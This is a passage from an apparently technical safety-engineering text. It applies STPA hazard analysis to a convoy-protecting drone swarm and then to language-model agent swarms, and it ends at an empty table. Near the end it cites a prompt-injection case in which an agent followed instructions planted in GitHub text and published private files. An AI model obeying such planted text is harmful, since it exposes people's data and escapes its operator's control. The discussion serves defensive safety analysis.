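The danger to the residents is the same in all three rows. Leveson and Thomas make this point about continuous and separate braking commands. The end time adds a third case, in which the fault is a wrong parameter. An analyst who changes the design has to move the entry to another guide word without losing it. The example swarm uses the third design because an end time works even if the supervisor is busy or out of contact.

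A permission that runs out mid-task needs a further rule, because starting a task and finishing it are different acts. In US aviation, a controller may clear a flight to depart with the condition "void if not off by" a certain time. According to Angle of Attack's *CLEARANCE VOID IF NOT OFF BY (TIME)*, a reprint of the official glossary, a pilot who misses that time may not depart on an instrument flight until air traffic control issues a new release. The flight plan stays valid. In the sample clearance in FLYING's *Is Busting a Void Time A BIG Deal?*, a pilot cleared at 16:20 must take off by 16:30 or tell the controller by 16:40 what they intend to do. With that report, the controller doesn't have to guess whether the aircraft is in the air.

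The swarm needs the same separation. If the permission to attack ends at 15:00:00 and a weapon flies for 10 seconds, the last safe moment for Engage is 14:59:50. A drone watching the road endangers nobody by continuing, so it should stay on watch when the permission to attack lapses, as long as it may still use the airspace. The fleet controller should ask for a renewal a few minutes before the permission ends and tell the convoy if it isn't renewed.

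### No single order for twelve drones

Whether one command came before another seems easy to settle with a clock, but twelve drones carry twelve clocks, and messages take time to travel between them. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), defined order without clocks. An event a happened before an event b in these cases:

- a and b take place in the same process, such as one drone's computer, and a comes first.
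- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt.
- a happened before some third event, which happened before b.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other, in which case neither can have influenced the other. Suppose the fleet controller sends one command to drone 3 and another to drone 7. Each drone receives its command after the controller sends it, but nothing connects the two receipts, so the swarm has no basis for ordering them. Lamport took the idea from special relativity, in which "different observers can disagree about which of two events happened first", as he wrote in a later note on the paper.

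Lamport also showed how to impose an order. Each computer keeps a counter, stamps its messages with the count, and moves its counter past any higher stamp it receives. A fixed ranking of the computers breaks ties, so they can all sort the same commands into the same order.

Ordering commands with Lamport's counters has two weaknesses in a swarm. A computer can carry out a command only after it has learned of every earlier command from all the others, so if the enemy shot down one drone, the rest would halt. Lamport acknowledged this and left failures to other work. The counters also don't account for anything that happens outside the network. In Lamport's example, someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a second request on another, and the system may put the second request first. The same could happen if a supervisor aborts a plan and then speaks to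 the convoy by voice radio, and the convoy's request for new cover receives a lower count than the abort. To prevent this, the supervisor could give the convoy the abort's count, or the designers could use real clocks that agree closely enough.

In the example swarm, only the fleet controller commands the drones, so it can number the commands with a single counter. A swarm with several controllers would need more than a counter, because their commands could also conflict.

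### Dropping one task and starting another

Suppose the designers split Assign Task into two commands, Drop Task and Start Task. To change the plan, the fleet controller sends all twelve drones Drop Task, then Start Task. The links can reorder messages, so each drone may receive the two commands in either order. That gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations, and all twelve drones receive Drop Task first in only one of them.

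The patterns are far from equally likely. If each drone has an independent 1 per cent chance of a swap, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

A fleet controller that changed the plan nine times in a mission could expect about one change to go wrong for at least one drone. This assumes that the links are disturbed independently, which would not be true under jamming. If the links were always disturbed together, the chance of any swap would fall to 1 per cent, but each swap would affect all twelve drones.

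If Start Task arrives before Drop Task, the result depends on how the commands are worded. If Drop Task means "drop the current task", the drone starts the new task, drops it at once and circles with nothing to do, while the fleet controller counts it as on watch. If the command names the old task, a drone that can hold two tasks ends up in the right state in either order. A drone that rejects new tasks while busy would reject Start Task, then drop the old task and also be left without a task.

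Strictly speaking, two commands swapped on the link are a loss scenario. The guide word "out of order" applies when the fleet controller itself sends Start Task before Drop Task. The distinction matters less if designers base the rule on what the drones have done instead of what the fleet controller has sent.

When drone 7 takes over watching a road from drone 3, drone 3 may leave before drone 7 arrives, even if each drone receives its own commands in the intended order, because nothing links the two events. The fleet controller should order drone 7 to start, wait for its report that it is watching the road, and only then order drone 3 to drop the task. Each step then happens before the next in Lamport's sense, whatever the delays. This handover takes longer and keeps both drones on the road for a while. If drone 7's report is lost, the handover stalls, but drone 3 keeps watching the road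 until it runs low on power.

### Why nobody can guarantee that an abort arrives

Reordering messages is a milder fault than losing one. The two generals problem describes the limits of communication when messages can be lost. Two divisions of an army on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Their generals can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) credits computer scientist Jim Gray with the well-known 1978 version and notes that the problem had appeared under another name in 1975.

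No fixed exchange of messages solves it. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* gives a proof by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack:

1. With no messages, the second general does not know of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible.
2. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
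3. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if the last message is lost.
4. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts step 2.

Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first message, B knows the plan. After B's acknowledgement arrives, A knows that B knows it, but B does not know that A knows this. To guarantee a joint attack, A and B would need common knowledge, which requires this chain to continue without end.

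An abort is easier in one respect, because a drone can stop without knowing what anybody else knows. One delivered message is enough, and an acknowledgement confirms to the supervisor that it arrived. But no exchange guarantees that either message gets through, and a supervisor who hears nothing cannot tell whether the link lost the abort or only the reply. Coordination again becomes impossible to guarantee when the abort and someone else's action depend on each other, for example if an aircraft will enter the area only once the drones have stopped and the drones will leave the convoy only if that aircraft is coming.

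Repeating a command protects against random message loss, but not against an enemy who jams every copy. If a link loses one message in ten at random, the chance of losing five in a row is 1 in 100,000. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study joint action when an adversary chooses which messages to drop. In an algorithm by Varghese and Lynch, one participant rolls a die with R sides and sends the result over R rounds of messages. The participants can disagree only if the die matches one particular number, which depends on the messages dropped. Because the adversary cannot see the die, the chance of disagreement falls to 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised the proven minimum from 1/(R + 1) to 1/R, matching the algorithm. Reducing the risk to 1 per cent therefore takes 100 rounds, or 100 seconds at one round a second, which is too slow to stop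 an attack.

The swarm's designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact, since it cannot receive new instructions then. They can require regular permission to keep releasing weapons. The fleet controller sends each drone a renewal signal every 2 seconds while the plan stands, and a drone that has received none for a set time releases no more weapons. After an abort, the fleet controller stops sending the signals, so the drones stop releasing weapons within that time even if the link loses every message. The fleet controller needs a similar signal from the supervisor, so if both links fail, the longest delay between the supervisor's abort and the last weapon release is the sum of the two time limits.

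A short limit stops attacks sooner but causes more false stops. With one signal in ten lost at random, a 4-second limit runs out after two losses in a row, which would happen to each drone about 16 times an hour. A 10-second limit runs out after five, which would happen about once every five hours across the whole swarm. These figures exclude jamming. An enemy who can jam the link can disarm the swarm and leave the convoy exposed (H-4). The stakeholders might accept that risk to prevent attacks that nobody can call off. They need not apply the same rule to watching the road, which a drone can continue alone until it has to fly home.

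### Four safeguards and their side effects

Designers commonly combine four safeguards. Sequence numbers mark the order in which a controller sent its commands. A version-bound approval names the exact plan that the supervisor read. An expiry time ends a permission automatically, and an acknowledgement confirms that a command arrived.

| Safeguard | Swapped task commands | Plan changed during review | Permission outlasts its purpose | Lost abort |
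|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | The drone can restore the order | No help | No help | No help |
| Version-bound approval | No help | The fleet controller rejects the approval | No help if the plan is unchanged | No help |
| Expiry time | No help | Limits the age of an approval | Ends the permission | Stops new attacks eventually |
| Acknowledgement | Shows which commands arrived | No help | No help | Confirms receipt, but silence proves nothing |

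Sequence numbers need a rule for gaps. A drone that receives command 8 before command 7 can wait, but if the link has lost command 7, the drone will wait forever unless the fleet controller resends it. Lamport mentions message numbers and acknowledgements together for this reason. An abort must never wait for missing commands. The drone should obey it at once and discard any attack order with a lower number that arrives later.

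If the supervisor presses Approve for plan 7 just as plan 8 replaces it, a fleet controller without version numbers may apply the approval to plan 8, which nobody has read. If each approval carries the plan's version number, the controller rejects the outdated approval. But if the software revises the plan every 20 seconds, these rejections would again trap the supervisor in an endless review cycle, so version-bound approval works only if the plan is also frozen during review. Version numbers also don't reveal when an unchanged plan is out of date because conditions have changed.

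Expiry times depend on clocks. Lamport gives the typical rate error of a quartz clock as one part in a million, or less than 0.04 seconds in ten hours. A wrongly set clock is a much bigger risk, so drones should compare clocks before take-off and subtract the largest likely error from every expiry time.

When commands require acknowledgement, a controller is likely to repeat any that go unanswered. Repeating Return or Abort is harmless, but repeating Engage may cause a second attack if the drone received the first command and only its reply was lost. The repeated command has to carry its original number so that the drone can recognise it and reply without firing again.

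An approval should expire, but an abort should stay in force until the supervisor approves another plan. When an approval expires, the swarm stops attacking and someone has to decide whether it may continue. If an abort expired, the swarm would resume an attack that a human had stopped, without any new decision. An expiry time could also cause a drone to discard a delayed abort while the attack was still under way. Sequence numbers let the fleet controller recognize and ignore an old abort that arrives after the supervisor has approved a new plan. An abort leaves the convoy without cover until a new plan is approved, so the fleet controller has to tell the convoy at once.

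### Catalogue entries for timing, order and duration

T stands for "timing", and each entry names the event that opens or closes the window. There is no entry for a Return command given too early because P-13 covers it. T-9 restates UCA-2, and T-11 applies only if the designers split Assign Task into two commands. Strictly speaking, T-12 and T-13 belong under "provided" because their fault is a wrong end time, but they are listed here because the danger comes from how long the permission lasts.

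| Entry | Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazards | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-1 | Early | The supervisor provides Approve Plan before the airspace on the planned routes opens to the swarm | H-3 | The plan has no start time |
| T-2 | Late | The supervisor provides Approve Plan after the convoy has entered the road that the plan was meant to cover | H-4 | No alert appears when the request becomes urgent |
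| T-3 | Late | The supervisor provides Abort after the last moment at which a drone can call off an attack on an unauthorised target | H-1 | The supervisor waits for a reply to an earlier message |
| T-4 | Late | The fleet controller provides Return after the drone's power has fallen below what it needs to reach a safe landing place | H-5 | The fleet controller waits for a replacement that is itself delayed |
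| T-5 | Late | The fleet controller provides Engage after a listed target has opened fire on the convoy, when an earlier attack would have been safe | H-4 | Constant revisions delay the approval of the plan |
| T-6 | Late | The fleet controller provides Engage when the weapon would arrive after the permission to attack has ended | H-1, H-3 | The software checks the permission only at the moment of release |
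| T-7 | Order | The fleet controller provides Assign Task for a new route before another drone has left that route | H-2 | The fleet controller treats a command it has sent as one the drone has carried out |
| T-8 | Order | The supervisor provides Approve Plan for a new plan before every drone has stopped carrying out the old one | H-2 | The display marks an abort as complete when only the fleet controller has received it |
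| T-9 | Duration | The fleet controller stops providing Assign Task before the convoy has passed the stretch of road under watch | H-4 | The fleet controller overestimates the convoy's speed |
| T-10 | Duration | The fleet controller continues providing Assign Task after the drone's permission to be in the area has ended | H-3 | Someone set a clock wrongly |
| T-11 | Order | The fleet controller provides Drop Task before the replacement drone is watching a road the convoy has yet to pass | H-4 | The software does not wait for the replacement's report |
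| T-12 | Duration | The supervisor provides Approve Plan with an end time later than the return of residents to the road | H-1 | The form fills in a standard end time |
| T-13 | Duration | The supervisor provides Approve Plan with an end time earlier than the convoy's arrival | H-4 | The convoy set out late, and nobody updated the plan |

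## Unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers

Each catalogue entry so far covers one command from one controller. Suppose the convoy's road is too long for a single ground station, so the designers split the swarm into two groups of six drones. Each group has its own fleet controller, North or South, and the two report their assignments to each other by radio. A drone watching a bridge between the groups crashes, and either controller could send a replacement.

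| | South sends a drone | South does not send one |
|---|---|---|
| **North sends a drone** | Two drones head for the same spot and may break separation [H-2] | One drone watches the bridge |
| **North does not send one** | One drone watches the bridge | Nobody watches the bridge [H-4] |

Assign Task is the right command for North unless South also sends a drone. An analyst can sometimes record this as an ordinary entry, with South's command in the context: "North provides Assign Task when South has already sent a drone." That does not work if both act within the second that a radio message takes to arrive, because neither command then happened before the other in Lamport's sense. Each fleet controller did what its rules require, and only the combination of their commands is unsafe.

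The designers could make North permanently responsible for the bridge, but then nobody covers it when North has no drone to spare. Alternatively, each fleet controller could wait for a random time of up to W seconds, announce that it is sending a drone, and stand down if it hears the other's announcement first. If an announcement takes d seconds to arrive, the chance that both send a drone is

1 − (1 − d/W)²

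If d is 1 second, that chance is 19 per cent with a maximum wait of 10 seconds and about 3 per cent with a maximum of 60 seconds. But with the 60-second maximum, the bridge goes without a replacement for an average of 20 seconds before any agent reacts.

### Parallel and hierarchical control

North and South are what Leveson and Thomas call parallel controllers. They share responsibility for a process, and neither can command the other. This arrangement is fast because neither controller needs the other's approval to act, but each has to rely on assumptions about what the other will do.

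In a hierarchy, a coordinator above North and South would decide which of them covers the bridge, which makes responsibilities clearer. But the coordinator learns about the crash only through the controllers below it, so it reacts later and depends on those controllers working properly. If North's ground station fails, the coordinator can no longer track six drones.

A controller can also skip a level. Pilots normally brake through the automatic system, but in an emergency they may be able to operate the brakes directly. A similar bypass would let the coordinator command North's drones when North fails. It would also give each of those drones two controllers, so the designers would need a rule for which command a drone obeys if North is in fact still working. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure diagram can expose such conflicts, which neither controller may be able to detect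 or resolve.

### When several people can abort

Stopping an attack is a good reason to use parallel control. Leveson and Thomas suggest that several operators might each have the power to abort an operation without going through a chain of command. The risk is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person is less likely to act because someone else could.

Suppose one supervisor working alone would stop 90 per cent of wrong attacks. Three equally alert supervisors acting independently would together miss only 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. If each relied on the other two and stopped only half of the wrong attacks, together they would miss 12.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one supervisor alone. Three supervisors would do worse than one only if each stopped less than a little under 54 per cent, so vigilance would have to fall a long way before adding people did harm. A smaller fall could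 still remove most of the benefit, as Skitka's results for two-person crews suggest.

Adding supervisors also increases false aborts. If each supervisor stops 2 per cent of sound plans, three of them stop almost 6 per cent, and each false abort may leave the convoy without cover.

Designers can reduce this diffusion of responsibility by naming one supervisor as responsible for each proposed attack and showing that name on every display. The other supervisors should keep the power to abort, since the named supervisor may be busy or wrong.

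Supervisors can also undo one another's commands. If one supervisor aborts an attack because people have gathered near the target, a colleague who doesn't know the reason may reverse the abort by approving a new plan that includes the same attack. Each command looks reasonable on its own, since stopping the attack was correct and the convoy needs a new plan. The fleet controller should therefore attach the reason for an abort to every later proposal that includes the aborted attack.

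### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. According to Leveson, the weather was clear, the identification and communication equipment was apparently working, and the crew of a radar aircraft (AWACS) was monitoring the area.

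The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same task force, which protected Kurdish refugees and enforced a no-fly zone, but authority over the helicopters was divided. The Military Coordination Center, on the Army side, had operational control, which includes assigning tasks. The air component, based at Incirlik in Turkey, had tactical control, which covers the local direction of movements, over every aircraft in the zone. The helicopters flew from Diyarbakir, and the coordination centre had its forward headquarters in an Iraqi village. Leveson considers the divided control, along with poor communication between the two commanders, a major contributor to the accident.

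The division had become more dangerous over time. In September 1991 the US commander in Europe reorganised the task force and ordered it to update its operations plan. In 1994 investigators found no evidence that anyone had completed the update. The change of mission had also led a person who was key to communication between the Air Force and the Army to leave, and nobody took over his duties. The task force's communications centre had no permanent Army liaison officer, although one was available on request.

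As a combination, the accident might read:

**The coordination centre sends helicopters into the zone and the air component sends fighters to patrol it, when news of the helicopters' flight has not reached the fighter pilots.**

Both commands had been part of daily operations for nearly three years. The accident also fits an ordinary entry, "the pilot fires when the aircraft is friendly", which the rules of engagement were meant to prevent. Those rules required a strict sequence of steps before firing, so the combination of commands does not explain the whole loss. But examining the combination leads an analyst to the vacant liaison role, which an analysis of the pilot's command might reach only after many steps. The investigation identified 130 factors. The military court-martialled one person, the senior director on the AWACS, and acquitted him.

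### STPA-Teaming

With twelve drones and two fleet controllers, there are too many possible combinations of commands to rely on an analyst thinking of the unsafe ones. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to make the search more systematic. The extension, called STPA-Teaming, changes three of STPA's four steps: the control structure shows how controllers work together, the search for unsafe commands covers combinations, and the loss scenarios include causes that arise from their collaboration.

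The first change is based on nine dynamics of collaboration that Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) set out in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*. The examples below apply them to the swarm.

| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | North and South keep the same list of targets |
| Lateral coordination | North and South agree which of them will cover the bridge |
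| Mutually closing control loops | A South drone's camera supplies the picture North needs to time an attack |
| Shared authority | North and South may both command a drone near the boundary |
| Transfer of authority | North hands that drone over to South |
| Dynamic authority | South may order attacks in North's area only while North is out of contact |
| Dynamic hierarchy | South starts to command North when the coordinator fails |
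| Dynamic membership | Some drones leave to recharge and others join |
| Dynamic connectivity | A hill cuts the link between two drones |

Each controller's process model has to cover the other controllers as well as the drones and their surroundings. North's model has to include what South has assigned, the state of the bridge in South's model, and whether the link between the two controllers works.

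Kopeikin and colleagues used the nine dynamics to classify 101 interactions between controllers in the aerospace literature. In their sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than systems already in use. They caution that the sample does not represent all systems.

To find unsafe combinations, the analyst lists every combination of commands that the controllers could give or withhold at the same time. Two controllers that can each give or withhold two commands produce 2⁴ = 16 combinations, from neither giving any command to both giving both. For each combination, the analyst identifies the contexts, if any, in which it would lead to a hazard. A second list of eight pairs covers timing, such as one controller ending its command before the other starts a different one.

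The procedure looks for four kinds of problem with authority. In the swarm, a gap arises when neither fleet controller covers the bridge, and an overlap arises when both do. A transfer can go wrong if North stops commanding a drone before South starts. A mismatch could arise if a drone still obeys North after South becomes responsible for it.

### Sixteen million combinations

Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. As an illustration, not taken from Kopeikin's study, suppose each of the twelve drones either has or has not received Assign Task, and either has or has not received Return. That makes 24 yes/no facts and

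2²⁴ = 16,777,216

combinations. An analyst who spent one second on each would need 194 days without a break.

Kopeikin manages this growth with an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search. The swarm shows how much such grouping can save and what it can hide:

| What the analyst distinguishes | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Which drones have received which commands | 16,777,216 |
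| How many drones have received neither command, only the first, only the second, or both | 455 |
| Whether none, some or all drones have received each command | 9 |

Reducing the 16.8 million combinations to 455 loses nothing if the drones are interchangeable. Drones are rarely interchangeable, though, since one may have a full battery and another may be the only one near the bridge.

The step to nine rows is much coarser. The single row "some drones have Assign Task and some have Return" contains 16,760,836 of the original combinations, or 99.9 per cent. In some of them, six drones watch the road while the other six fly home, which may be what the supervisor wants. In others, six drones have received both commands and the other six neither. An analyst who marked the whole row as safe would miss that conflict.

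The analyst should therefore choose groups that separate safe cases from unsafe ones. For the bridge, "none, one or more than one" is more useful than "none, some or all", because exactly one drone is the safe number. Both groupings give nine rows for two commands, but the first separates the safe case from the overlap. If a row still mixes safe and unsafe cases, the analyst has to divide it further.

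Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that a previous hazard analysis of the same system had not found. This suggests that examining combinations of commands draws attention to problems that examining single commands can miss. It is weaker evidence that the method caused the difference, because a second analysis by a new analyst often finds something new with any method. A fairer test would give two similar teams the same system and the same amount of time, and let only one use the extension.

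Bishop (2024), who did not invent the method, applied it in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* to aircraft that exchange data by laser. Two aircraft have to keep their beams pointed at each other in flight, so neither can maintain the link alone. Bishop identified ways the link could be lost through flawed coordination as well as failures of individual parts.

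### STPA-Coordination

STPA-Coordination, an older extension of STPA, focuses on why controllers fail to coordinate, which a list of unsafe combinations does not explain. Kip Johnson (not the Johnson of the 2021 drone study) introduced it in his MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017). It gives the analyst four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements to check, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding.

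For the bridge, an analyst might ask:

- **Authority:** Which fleet controller may send a drone, and do both know it?
- **Communication:** Does North's announcement reach South in time?
- **Feedback:** Can North tell whether South's drone has arrived?
- **Predictability:** Can North tell what South will do if it hears nothing?
- **Common understanding:** Does "covered" mean that a drone is on its way or that it is already watching?

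Coordination is therefore more than communication. *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from the thesis. A perfect radio link would not help if South announced that the bridge was covered as soon as its drone took off, and North thought this meant a drone was already there.

Kip Johnson compared his results with an official hazard analysis of flying uncrewed aircraft alongside military and civil traffic, and reported hazardous scenarios and recommendations that the official analysis did not include. He also applied the accident-investigation version of the method to a 2003 Patriot friendly-fire case and reported similar benefits over the official investigations. Both comparisons have the same weakness as Kopeikin's, because the person who devised the method also carried out the new analysis.

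The extra questions take time to answer. Pennington and colleagues needed 54 hours to build a computer model of an STPA-Coordination analysis for a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one. They noted that the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system.

### The Valkyrie drone operators

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from people operating real drones. It applies STPA-Coordination to a course that certifies operators of Valkyrie, a drone swarm system. The researchers work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which runs the programme. Their study builds on *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which used the method for teams of people and AI agents.

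The five-day course consisted of a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Operators switched between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks and watched the results, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes, instructors' debriefings and structured reviews after the exercises. They looked most closely at two flying sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted the first, and the operators completed the second in poor visibility under low cloud.

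Operators were occasionally unsure whether a message was an order or a remark from a peer, particularly when they were switching roles. This delayed tasks and left people with different expectations. Each operator knew both jobs, but the same words from the same person could lose their authority after a switch. Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the interface show which role a command comes from.

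The second problem was that alerts such as "new detection", though useful, sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed cues or responded late. Operators were also unsure which sensor the system would prioritize and whether a drone would continue its task. By contrast, the automatic procedures for a lost link or a low battery worked reliably.

The operators managed at most three drones, a quarter of the number in the example swarm. The course required no more than three, so the study does not establish how many an operator can handle. But it suggests that the earlier estimate of the supervisor's workload was too low. At the alert rate and handling time assumed there, three drones would take up only 37.5 per cent of an operator's time. Each drone would have to raise an alert every 45 seconds to take up all of it. Real alerts may have been that frequent for short periods, taken longer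 to handle, or arrived while an operator was busy with a landing.

Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the resulting design rules and training "directly improved" predictability and clarity about authority, but they don't support this by comparing operators before and after the changes, or with and without them. The study is better evidence that these coordination problems occur, even with few drones and trained operators, than that STPA-Coordination fixes them.

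### What counts as a command in a swarm without a leader

When nobody is in charge, the Valkyrie operators' confusion over authority becomes a question of what counts as a command. Suppose the designers remove both fleet controllers and let each drone choose its own task from what it sees and what the others report. If drone 3 transmits "bridge unwatched" and drone 7 flies to the bridge, it is unclear whether drone 3 gave a command. Leveson and Thomas would probably say it did not, because triggering a response is not control. They draw messages between equals as horizontal arrows, separate from commands and feedback.

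One solution is to treat each drone as the controller of its own equipment. Its commands are its decisions to take a task, attack or go home, and it uses messages from other drones as information. Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues analysed cars this way in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving* (2016), for a competition in which vehicles from ten university teams were due to merge convoys and cross a junction by exchanging radio messages. They studied the control module in their own vehicles, combined other vehicles' messages with sensor data, and found 98 unsafe control actions. In one, the module switches on cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. This could happen if radio communication and the car's own sensors fail at the same time.

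This approach suits vehicles from different makers, because each maker can change only its own vehicles. It handles the combined actions of several vehicles less well. For example, two merging cars may move into the same gap. An analyst who assumes the worst of the surroundings can prevent this by requiring each car to wait until the gap is certain to stay free, but then all the cars may wait. On a motorway this causes delays, but if a convoy's drones all hold back, no drone watches the road.

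An analyst who treats messages between peers as commands can apply the four guide words to them, asking what happens if drone 3 doesn't send "bridge unwatched", sends it when the bridge is covered, or sends it late. This makes the analysis larger. Twelve drones have 12 × 11 = 132 one-way channels, so two kinds of message under four guide words would make 1,056 questions, though identical drones can share most of the answers. Calling a message a command also wrongly implies that the sender has authority over the other drones. If several drones answer the same message, or none does, the sender may have done nothing wrong. This approach also misses coordination without messages. Drones may watch where others fly and move accordingly, and software agents may use channels that nobody approved.

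The third candidate for controller is the designer of the rules that all the drones follow. The rules are the commands, and tests and mission logs are the feedback. Leveson and Thomas accept indirect control of this kind, such as an airline's standard operating procedures. They also point out that if each airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many might try to land in Chicago at 5 p.m., so air traffic control restricts each airline for the sake of the whole. A leaderless swarm has no such controller in flight, so the shared rules have to restrict each drone in advance.

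The random wait from the bridge example shows what can go wrong. With two fleet controllers and a maximum wait of 60 seconds, the chance of a double response was about 3 per cent. If any of n drones may respond, and all can hear one another, the chance that more than one sets off is

1 − (1 − d/W)ⁿ

For the eleven drones left after a crash, this chance is 17 per cent with a 60-second maximum wait and 69 per cent with a 10-second one. The designer would have to raise the maximum to about five and a half minutes to return to 3 per cent. This would add less delay than the maximum suggests, because the shortest of eleven random waits would average only 27 seconds. The hazard comes from using a maximum wait that suited two controllers in a group of eleven, and no single drone's command is at fault.

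Even a correct rule can't make up for too few drones. Suppose the road has thirteen stretches and the swarm has twelve drones, each under orders to move into any neighbouring stretch that is unwatched. Each move leaves the drone's previous stretch unwatched, so there is always one unwatched stretch, however long the drones keep moving. An analyst studying a single drone would find a conflict, since staying leaves the next stretch unwatched and moving leaves the current one unwatched. The analyst would have to count the drones and the stretches to see the reason for the conflict and the remedy, which is to tell the convoy which stretch is unwatched.

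The designer is therefore the best starting point for studying group behaviour, but an analysis limited to the designer would miss a drone that misapplies a sound rule because its position data is old. It would also need simulation or test flights to discover which patterns a rule produces. The designer can't intervene during a mission, and a swarm with drones from several makers has several designers, who may never have compared their rules. For the example swarm, an analyst should first check whether the shared rules can produce unsafe patterns, then treat each drone as a controller and its neighbours' messages as information that may be missing, late or wrong.

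### Catalogue entries for combinations

In this section, C stands for "combination", so C-1 here is not the earlier controller constraint C-1. C-1 to C-7 apply to the design with two fleet controllers, C-8 to C-10 to a swarm with several supervisors, and C-11 and C-12 to a swarm without a leader.

| Entry | Kind | Unsafe combination | Hazards | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-1 | Overlap | Both fleet controllers provide Assign Task for the same unwatched stretch of road when it has room for only one drone | H-2 | Each sends its command before the other's announcement arrives |
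| C-2 | Gap | Neither fleet controller provides Assign Task when nobody is watching a stretch that the convoy has yet to pass | H-4 | Each takes the stretch to be the other's responsibility |
| C-3 | Gap | Both fleet controllers provide Return when their two drones are the only ones watching a road the convoy has yet to pass | H-4 | Each counts on the other's drone to stay |
| C-4 | Transfer | One fleet controller stops providing Assign Task before the other starts to provide it for a road the convoy has yet to pass | H-4 | The first assumes that its handover message arrived |
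| C-5 | Mismatch | North provides Assign Task for a new job after South has taken over the drone and assigned it to a road the convoy has yet to pass | H-4 | The drone still accepts commands from both |
| C-6 | Overlap | Both fleet controllers provide Engage against the same target when one weapon will stop it and protected people could reach it before the second weapon arrives | H-1 | The fleet controllers share a target list but not their attack orders |
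| C-7 | Gap | Neither fleet controller provides Engage when a listed target is attacking the convoy and either could safely hit it | H-4 | Each holds fire to avoid a double attack |
| C-8 | Gap | No supervisor provides Abort when a drone is about to engage an unauthorised target | H-1 | Each supervisor expects another to act |
| C-9 | Mismatch | One supervisor provides Abort and another then provides Approve Plan for the same attack when it would put protected people within the weapon's reach | H-1 | The new proposal does not show the reason for the abort |
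| C-10 | Overlap | Two supervisors provide Approve Plan for different groups when the planned routes cross at the same height and time | H-2 | Each display shows only one group's routes |
| C-11 | Overlap | Several drones assign themselves to the same unwatched stretch when it has room for only one | H-2 | The designer chose the maximum wait from tests with two drones |
| C-12 | Gap | Every drone keeps its current task when nobody is watching a stretch that the convoy has yet to pass | H-4 | The shared rules forbid a drone to leave a stretch that it alone is watching |

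## Unsafe commands in swarms of software agents

Software agents can also form swarms. In a language-model agent, a language model reads text, chooses the next step and carries it out by calling tools, which are other programs that search files, send email or change a database. It is even harder to tell whether a message counts as a command in these swarms than among leaderless drones, because a language model receives commands, messages from other agents and the results of its own work all as text.

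### A control structure for language-model agents

Suppose a clinic uses a group of agents to move its patient records to a new server and then erase the old copies.

| Controller | Commands | Recipient | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (human) | Delegate Task, Stop | Coordinating agent | Progress reports, alerts |
| Operator (human) | Grant Access, Revoke Access | Access controls of the servers | List of permissions, log of their use |
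| Coordinating agent | Delegate Task, Stop | Worker agents | Messages and results |
| Worker agents | Tool calls, including Erase | Tools | Output of the tools |

The workers also post messages in a shared log, which the diagram would show as horizontal arrows between them.

The table lists a worker as both a recipient and a controller because it takes tasks from the coordinating agent and gives commands to tools. An analyst therefore has to ask how the worker might misread a task and which tool calls would be dangerous. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes this dual role for AI systems in general. If a worker can start further agents, it also becomes a coordinator, and the diagram gains a level while the job is running.

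Feedback can also act as a command. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An agent read text there in which someone had planted instructions, then opened private files and published their contents. On a diagram, that text would be a tool's output, with no authority. For every feedback arrow that ends at a language model, the analyst therefore has to ask what would happen if the text read like an order.

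### Catalogue entries for software agents

The clinic's job needs its own losses and hazards, marked here with an S for "software".

- LS-1: Someone's data is lost, wrong or open to outsiders.
- LS-2: Work on which people depend does not get done.

The hazards are:

- HS-1: A person or agent has access to data or systems that their current work does not require [LS-1].
- HS-2: Records that the clinic needs exist in no complete copy [LS-1, LS-2].
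- HS-3: An agent acts outside the job that the operator set, or after the job has ended [LS-1].
- HS-4: The group does not do a task on which people depend [LS-2].

Erase stands for any irreversible tool call, such as a payment or an email to a stranger. Stop is a continuous command in this design because the agents stay halted until the operator lifts it. Grant Access and Revoke Access are separate commands, so access that lasts too long counts as a missing or late Revoke Access.

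| Entry | Guide word | Unsafe control action | Hazards | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
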